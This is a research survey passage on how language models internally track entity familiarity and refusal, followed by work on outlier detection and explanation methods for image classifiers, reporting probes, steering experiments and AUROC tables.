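Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested whether recognition leads to refusal in newer models. The questions were in Polish and asked for one sentence about an athlete, writer, musician or city. The dataset had 1,200 real entities, from obscure to famous, and 240 invented ones. For each model, Brzezinka trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The table shows how well the probe separated real entities from invented ones, and how many questions the model refused to answer.

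| Model | Probe's AUROC (%) | Refusals, real entities | Refusals, invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 93.4 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| PLLuM-12B | 90.3 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 87.1 | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.9 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |

All four models contained information about whether an entity was real, but three of them never refused to answer. Some of that information is in the spelling, since a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 78.6%. The three models that never refused were often wrong, and Qwen3-14B was right only 16% of the time even for the most popular tenth of entities.

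Brzezinka then steered Gemma-4-12B using the average difference between its activations for well-known athletes and for the rest. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. This effect on fabrication is clearer than the one Ferrando and colleagues found.

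This result calls for caution because each group had only 42 athletes and the direction was tested on the same athletes it came from, although it separated held-out athletes equally well. Brzezinka also added the direction at every position while the model wrote, so the result doesn't prove that the model normally decides this way. Random directions of the same size reduced the output to nonsense, so they are little use as a control.

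### Why Haiku and Qwen have opposite defaults

In a conversation, Haiku refuses to answer by default unless recognition overrides that default. Mazzaccara and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3-4B, which expresses certainty unless a small group of uncertainty features overrides it, so the same kind of error needs opposite corrections in the two models.

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
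| Questions | facts about named people | what follows from a short story |
| Default | refusal | certainty |
| Override | known-answer features | uncertainty features |
| Cause of a confident error | override active without the fact | override too weak |
| What corrected it | suppressing the override | strengthening the override |

The model's architecture can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku switches from refusing to guessing when the conversation format is removed. This suggests that training also matters. A base model learns to continue text plausibly, and developers then teach it to decline some questions. Ferrando and colleagues found recognition features in the base model and could use them to change refusals in the chat model, which supports this account. Recognition evidently develops first, and later training connects it to refusal.

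Brzezinka's results suggest that this connection doesn't appear by itself. PLLuM-12B is a version of Mistral-NeMo-12B with further training on Polish text. The extra training raised the rank correlation between the probe's scores and an entity's popularity from 0.10 to 0.28, but the model still never refused. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tests whether models recognise particular names, also found one group of models that often declines and another that never does.

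The task also affects whether a model answers confidently. In the stories that tested words such as "might", Mazzaccara and colleagues wrote the start of the model's answer, for example "The stamp". The model had to finish the sentence, so it couldn't begin with an apology as Haiku does. When the instructions offered "I don't know" as a reply, the model usually gave it in the stories that left the answer open.

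Even one model can behave differently across similar questions. Gemma-4-12B declined between 52% and 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) offers a possible reason for such differences. For some relations, a single linear formula takes a model from its representation of a subject $s$ to the answer $o$:

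$$o\approx Ws+b$$

Such a formula gives an output for any subject, known or not. Where it fits a relation poorly, the model may need facts about the particular subject, and without them it may be more likely to refuse. In the paper's tests, four chat models were asked about made-up subjects across 15 relations. The better the formula fitted a relation, the more often the models invented an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

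Differences in training and task could together explain the opposite defaults. Haiku also has features that push towards naming a sport, but its refusal features outweigh them. Qwen3-4B's certainty may come from the same push to complete the sentence, without a refusal default to counter it. This is a guess, because neither study used the other's questions.

### How much the features explain

Lindsey and colleagues warn that their features capture only part of the mechanism. They often had to set features far above their normal strength to change the answer, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question. An attribution graph also shows the influence of active features but doesn't explain why others stayed inactive, which is a serious gap when the error is a failure to refuse. The researchers worked around this gap for the Karpathy question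 by comparing it with the Jordan and Batson questions, but this requires already knowing which features to look for.

An informal replication on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, had mixed results. It used the base model, which does not refuse by default. It took 4,697 features that were active for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not for the same sentence about Michael Batkin, and added them to the Batkin sentence at twice their strength. This raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction.

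The post presents this as evidence that recognition can cause a model to make up an answer. But the features changed the model's guess without making it more confident. Its top guess before the intervention, "golf", had a probability of 12.1%, and the highest probability barely changed afterward. The features also include facts about Jordan, so the experiment may have transferred his sport rather than a general sense of familiarity.

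The ablations were less successful. Removing all 4,697 features from the Jordan sentence lowered the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by almost as much. Removing 106 features shared by three famous names, and inactive for the unknown ones, had little effect. The author concludes that recognition in this model is spread over thousands of features. Another possibility is that the shared features affect whether a model answers. This effect wouldn't show up in a base model, which always continues the sentence. Repeating the ablations on the chat version and counting refusals would test this possibility.

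## Does improving confidence improve explanations, and the reverse?

Suppressing Claude 3.5 Haiku's known-answer features removed a confident error, but engineers can rarely pick out the right features by hand and are more likely to retrain the network or add a detector. If unreliable confidence and unreliable explanations have a common cause, fixing one should also improve the other.

Some ways of correcting confidence can't test whether explanations improve with it, because they don't change what causes the problem. Temperature scaling never changes a label, so the smallest change to an image that would alter its label stays the same. Steering a model's stated confidence doesn't change the answer it has already given. Retraining is a better test, and there were early signs of a link. Ensembles and input dropout made image classifiers need more pixels to become confident, and entropy-based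 retraining made language networks need more words.

### Training on the worst nearby image

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, combine two kinds of training in a method called RATIO. The first is adversarial training. For each ordinary image, the program searches among nearby images for the one with the highest loss and trains the network on that image with the original label. The second does the same for outliers, where the loss is lowest if all $K$ classes get equal probability. With $\delta$ as the change to the image and $\lambda$ as the weight of the outlier term, the network minimises

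$$\mathbb E_{\text{ordinary}}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_i}-\log p_y(x+\delta)\Bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_o}-\frac1K\sum_{k}\log p_k(x+\delta)\Bigr]$$

For CIFAR-10, the limit $\epsilon_o$ on changes to outliers was 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, shifts each value by less than five on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The outliers came from a collection of 80 million small photographs, and the tests used other datasets. The second term resembles what Hein and colleagues did with altered noise, but it uses photographs instead.

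The toy classifier of dogs and cars shows why this training might also improve explanations. Suppose that a small change to an image can switch on all forty weak features but can't add a snout. If the image had none of the features, the change raises its score from 0 to 4 and the confidence from 0.50 to 0.98, although a person would see no difference. Adversarial training would lower the weak features' weights. At 0.01 each, they would raise the score to only 0.4 and the confidence to 0.60. Reaching 0.98 would then take a snout and fur, which a person can see. The outlier term would also lower the weights of fur and grass, because a cow on a lawn should get equal probabilities. Fur and grass are real evidence of a dog, so accuracy would probably fall.

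Augustin and colleagues explain predictions with visual counterfactuals, which are images close to the original that the network assigns to some class $t$ with as much confidence as possible:

$$x^{(t)}=\arg\max_{\|z-x\|\le\epsilon}p_t(z)$$

With a standard network, the search quickly reaches very high confidence by adding fine noise. With RATIO, recognisable features of the class appear, such as pointed ears for cats, antlers for deer and wheels for trucks.

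The table shows, in per cent, how different kinds of training affected CIFAR-10 networks. In the columns marked "attacked", a search first altered each test image to make the result as bad as possible. The detection scores use softmax confidence calibrated with temperature scaling.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy, attacked | Mean confidence on outliers | AUROC | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
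| Standard | 96.2 | 0.0 | 62.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 |
| Unaltered outliers | 96.4 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 96.5 | 8.7 |
| Altered outliers | 94.1 | 52.3 | 39.1 | 94.7 | 81.9 |
| Altered ordinary images ($\epsilon_i=0.5$) | 90.8 | 70.4 | 55.8 | 88.9 | 57.4 |
| Both altered (RATIO, $\epsilon_i=0.25$) | 93.5 | 70.5 | 33.9 | 95.0 | 84.3 |

Confidence on outliers and the quality of counterfactual explanations can each improve without the other. Adversarial training on ordinary images alone produced counterfactuals about as good as RATIO's, but mean confidence on outliers stayed at 55.8%. Training on unaltered outliers nearly halved the confidence, but the network still had no robustness to small changes, and Augustin and colleagues consider such robustness necessary for meaningful counterfactuals.

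The best evidence for a common cause comes from the network trained on altered outliers. Although it never trained on altered ordinary images, its accuracy under attack rose from zero to 52.3%, and some class features appeared in its counterfactuals. This network was a ResNet-18, while the other four were ResNet-50s. The researchers attribute the results to the network learning to ignore meaningless patterns in outliers, and then ignoring them in ordinary images too.

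They also started the search from outliers and raised the confidence in the class that the network already predicted. Class features appeared with every method, but the network trained only on altered ordinary images was confident before strong features were visible. RATIO's confidence was usually high only after strong features appeared, so an engineer could treat high confidence from RATIO as a sign that the image contains something a person would recognise.

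However, RATIO reduced accuracy by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 7 points on CIFAR-100, and it raised the calibration error on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 1.0% to 2.7%. On CIFAR-100, training on unaltered outliers was better for detection without an attack, with an AUROC of 91.9% compared with 86.9% for RATIO, and it lost almost no accuracy. Under attack, however, its AUROC was only 14.6%, compared with 54.5% for RATIO.

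In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 outlier detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in various ways. They found that more accurate networks are not necessarily better at detecting outliers, contrary to a common assumption.

The evidence about explanations is weaker than the evidence about confidence because Augustin and colleagues judged the counterfactuals by eye. The search measured confidence, so we know that the whole change raises it, but not whether the pointed ears caused the increase or whether the network relied on ears to recognise the cats in its training photographs.

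### Interactions between parts of an image

Cheng, Jiang and Li (2025), in *A Unified Interpretation of Training-Time Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked for something that different training methods for outlier detection have in common. They divide an image into patches and measure how sets of patches act together. Let $v(x_T)$ be the log-odds of the predicted class when only the patches in $T$ are visible and average values replace the others. The interaction of a set $S$ is

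$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(x_T)$$

Suppose that two patches show the two halves of a dog's ear. If the log-odds are 3 with both patches visible, 0.5 with either one alone and 0 with neither, the interaction is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 2. This is the part of the effect that requires both patches. The number of patches in $S$ is the interaction's order, and Cheng and colleagues call interactions of a high order complex. The effects of all the visible sets, including the empty one, add up to the output:

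$$v(x_T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}I(S)$$

The toy classifier has no interactions above order one because its score is a plain weighted sum.

An image with $n$ patches has $2^n$ possible sets of patches, so Cheng and colleagues limited the number to 4,096 by choosing 12 patches at random from the centre of each image. The choice of patches seems to matter little. When they repeated the measurement on four images with a different random choice, the distributions of strength across orders had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.89, where 1 means identical.

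They compared standard networks with networks trained by four other methods. Two of the methods normalise the logits or activations, and the other two add altered images. On outliers, networks trained by any of the four had a larger share of their interaction strength in sets of more than nine patches and a smaller share in sets of fewer than three. These networks also detected outliers better. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC rose from 88.5% to between 92.6% and 96.9%.

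This is only a correlation, so Cheng and colleagues also changed the interactions directly. To suppress complex ones, they took the difference between the network's logits with 70% and 100% of the patches visible, and trained the network so that this difference favoured no class. To suppress simple ones, they did the same with 0% and 30% of the patches visible. The table gives the average AUROC (%) over four sets of outliers.

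| Training data | Network | Standard | Complex interactions suppressed | Simple interactions suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 88.5 | 73.1 | 89.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 89.1 | 69.3 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-40-2 | 89.0 | 70.2 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 78.2 | 51.5 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 78.3 | 58.8 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-40-2 | 76.9 | 54.5 | 73.9 |

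Suppressing complex interactions lowered the AUROC by 15 to 27 points. This may be because a complex interaction contributes only when all its patches are present, so it contributes nothing for an outlier with only a few of a class's parts. A simple interaction may need only a patch of blue sky, which can appear in both ordinary images and outliers.

The intervention may also have damaged the networks more generally. Cheng and colleagues do not report the networks' classification accuracy, and a network that learns to ignore the last 30% of an image may perform worse overall. Suppressing simple interactions lowered the AUROC slightly on average, so shifting a network towards complex interactions is not enough to improve detection.

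The researchers also compared the average interactions of ordinary images with those of outliers. In standard networks, near outliers were much more similar to ordinary images than far outliers were, and all four training methods reduced both similarities. This fits Karmacharya and colleagues' results on near outliers. But the comparison identifies interactions by patch position, so the same ear in two places counts as two interactions.

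#### Are complex interactions harder to explain?

Methods that score one patch at a time probably obscure interactions between patches. Suppose that ten patches raise the model's output by 3 when all of them are present, and have no effect otherwise. Shapley values divide the 3 equally, so each patch gets 0.3 and the heatmap is flat. Leave-one-out gives each patch a score of 3, because removing any one of them removes the whole effect, and the scores add up to 30. Both results are correct by their own definitions, but neither shows that the patches matter only as a group.

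Listing the interactions would show this, provided there are few of them. One of the paper's main arguments for this kind of explanation is a proof that trained networks have only a few strong interactions. The proof assumes the network has no interactions of very high order, which fits poorly with the main finding that outlier-aware training strengthens high-order ones.

Complex interactions can still be simple to describe. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (2021) points out that these interactions also measure how removing a few pixels destroys a pattern that covers the whole image. "The entire dog must be visible" is easier to understand than a list of ten patches. A network that needs the entire dog is also less likely to classify an image from the scattered pixels that Carter and colleagues found sufficient.

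Adversarial training may push networks in the other direction. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) attributes its success to more class-specific low-order interactions. If so, the two halves of RATIO could have opposite effects on complexity even though both lower confidence on meaningless patterns. The two findings may not conflict, though, because the 2021 paper uses an older measure, which Zhang and Chen (2020) define for pairs of pixels in *Technical Note*. Its order is the number of other pixels visible when the pair's joint effect is measured. When many are visible, that effect includes the pair's simple interactions as well as its complex ones, so "high-order" means something different in the two measures.

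### Turning explanations into detectors

Other researchers do the reverse and use an explanation as the outlier score. They compare its AUROC with that of softmax confidence on the same images.

In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) use the size of a formally verified explanation. This is a set of pixels $A$ that guarantees the label as long as every other pixel changes by at most $\epsilon$:

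$$x'_A=x_A\ \text{ and }\ |x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{ for } i\notin A\quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{label}(x')=\text{label}(x)$$

The VeriX+ system first ranks the pixels by how far changing each one alone could lower the score of the predicted class. Starting with the least sensitive pixels, it uses a verification program to check whether a whole batch can vary freely without changing the label. If the program can't prove this, VeriX+ splits the batch in half and tries again. The pixels that it can't prove safe to vary form the explanation.

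Wu and colleagues tested explanation size on a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. The outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs, cropped and converted to greyscale. Explanation size had an AUROC of 93% on the photographs and 98% on the signs, and beat softmax confidence on both. However, both sets of outliers are very different from handwritten digits. Explanation size is also slow to compute, since a verified explanation for this network took 42 seconds on average, whereas softmax confidence needs one run of the network.

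The size mainly reflects how close an image is to a change of label. In a linear classifier with two classes, weights $w_i$ and a logit gap $d$, a set is sufficient if

$$\epsilon\sum_{i\notin A}|w_i|<|d|$$

The weights are the same for every image, so the size of the smallest such set depends only on $|d|$, just as confidence does. In a deep network, sensitivity to each pixel varies between images. Confidence lacks this information, which could explain why the size of the set is a better detector.

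VeriX+ also gives some evidence for the first direction, that better training improves explanations. On correctly classified images, an adversarially trained digit classifier had explanations 28% smaller on average than a standard one's (128 pixels compared with 177). These averages exclude images whose predicted label stays the same however all the pixels are changed within the allowed limits. Such images made up 52.3% of the sample for the adversarially trained network and 4% for the standard one, so counting their explanations as zero pixels would widen the gap.

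Wu and colleagues see smaller explanations as an improvement, whereas Carter and colleagues see small sufficient subsets as a warning, because their methods treat the remaining pixels differently. Carter and colleagues mask those pixels completely, so a small subset means that the network can classify the image from little evidence. Wu and colleagues' method, VeriX+, changes them only slightly, so a small subset means that the label is stable under such changes. This may also be why misclassified digits had larger explanations than correctly classified ones in VeriX+ (399 pixels compared with 177), while misclassified images had smaller subsets in Carter and colleagues' study.

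#### Distances to other classes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* measures closeness to a change of label more cheaply. The main version uses the activations $h(x)$ before the logits. For each class $y$ other than the predicted one, it finds a counterfactual $h_y$, an activation vector that the network assigns to $y$. The score averages the distances to these counterfactuals and divides by the distance to the training mean $\mu$:

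$$S(x)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y\ne\hat y}\frac{\|h_y-h(x)\|}{\|h(x)-\mu\|}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class, and a low score marks an outlier. To save time, the experiments used training examples from other classes as counterfactuals.

The explanation is then a set of training images. In one case, a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 labelled an 8 as a 3. The nearest training images included 2s that were closer to the 8 than any 3 was, which suggests to a user that the image belongs to neither class.

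#### Heatmaps and parts

Hornauer and Belagiannis (2023), in *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, a decoder, on its features and predicted class. The decoder learns to produce an empty heatmap for ordinary images and a strong one for outliers, so the heatmap both detects an outlier and marks the unfamiliar regions. They report that the method mostly outperforms earlier ones on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. But the decoder needs sample outliers for training, between 500 and 80,000 in their experiments. Because softmax confidence doesn't need any, these samples may account for much of any advantage the decoder has over it.

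Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification*, look for familiar parts instead. They train a few small pattern detectors on the classifier's last convolutional layer, each of which should respond strongly at exactly one place in every training image. On photographs of cars, one might learn to find a wheel. If $H_i(x)$ is the strongest response of detector $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ describe its usual range, the score averages

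$$C_i(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(H_i(x)-\mu_i)/\sigma_i}}$$

over the detectors. A user can compare the highlighted part of a new image with the same detector's response to a training image.

The table compares the AUROC, in per cent, of softmax confidence with that of the two scores for which both figures are available. The counterfactual results are averages over four sets of outliers, and the part scores use six detectors shared by all classes.

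| Score | Ordinary images | Outliers | Softmax confidence | Explanation-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual distance | CIFAR-10 | four sets | 90.7 | 93.5 |
| Counterfactual distance | CIFAR-100 | four sets | 79.3 | 97.1 |
| Counterfactual distance | ImageNet-200 | four sets | 87.0 | 92.6 |
| Part patterns | car models | everyday objects | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| Part patterns | car models | birds | 97.6 | 99.8 |
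| Part patterns | bird species | everyday objects | 96.1 | 93.7 |
| Part patterns | bird species | cars | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| Part patterns | everyday objects | birds | 87.2 | 71.7 |
| Part patterns | everyday objects | cars | 85.3 | 41.0 |

Part patterns work best when all the training images show the same kind of thing. The everyday objects come from Caltech-101, where few parts recur across 101 very different categories. Xu-Darme and colleagues also point out that it contains birds and cars, so these outliers aren't entirely new. This overlap can't be the whole explanation, since softmax confidence separated the same images fairly well. Learning separate detectors for each class raised the AUROC on cars to 67.0%, still well below the AUROC for softmax confidence.

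### A good detector can come with a bad explanation

Rescaling the confidence with any increasing function doesn't change how it ranks images, so its AUROC stays the same. An explanation-based score with a higher AUROC must therefore contain information about unfamiliarity that the confidence lacks.

The usefulness of counterfactual distance for detecting out-of-distribution inputs may have little to do with the explanation. On CIFAR-10, a fast approximation of the distance to the decision boundary, which uses no counterfactuals, had an AUROC of 93.2%, almost the same as the 93.5% for counterfactual distance. On CIFAR-100 the approximation reached only 82.0%, so the counterfactual search, or at least the comparison with real training images, helped there.

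A better AUROC also doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it identifies what produced the prediction. Suppose a program draws a cross in the corner of every image and makes it brighter as the Mahalanobis distance increases. The brightness would have the same AUROC as the distance, but the cross wouldn't explain the prediction. A milder form of this objection applies to the heatmap decoder, because its training rewards maps that mark outliers and doesn't test whether the marked regions affected the classifier's decision.

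Counterfactuals taken from the training set have a similar problem. They are real images, so they look sensible whatever features the network uses. The paper acknowledges that its evidence for the explanations consists of case studies and that their practical value is hard to assess.

An explanation based on part patterns can be faithful to the outlier detector without being faithful to the classifier. The outlier score is an average of the part scores, so they explain it exactly. But Xu-Darme and colleagues add the pattern detectors after training, and the classifier may rely on quite different patterns. People may also give the parts the wrong names. When the researchers blurred photographs of birds more and more, the average part score of a ResNet-50 tended to rise (rank correlation 0.95), so the detectors probably weren't responding only to the fine detail of a beak or a wing. With a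 VGG19, the score fell steadily, as expected.

VeriX+ has the strongest guarantee, since the verifier proves that the label can't change while the chosen pixels stay fixed and the others stay within $\epsilon$ of their original values. The confidence may still vary, and the proof doesn't identify the features inside the network that respond to the chosen pixels.

A faithful explanation can also be a poor detector. An accurate explanation of the toy classifier's prediction for a cow on grass would list fur and grass, as it might for a real dog on a lawn. Results on SSB-Hard, whose outliers are the most likely to share features with the known classes, are consistent with this. Counterfactual distance, the explanation-based score, had an AUROC of 80.6%, barely better than the 80.3% for softmax confidence.
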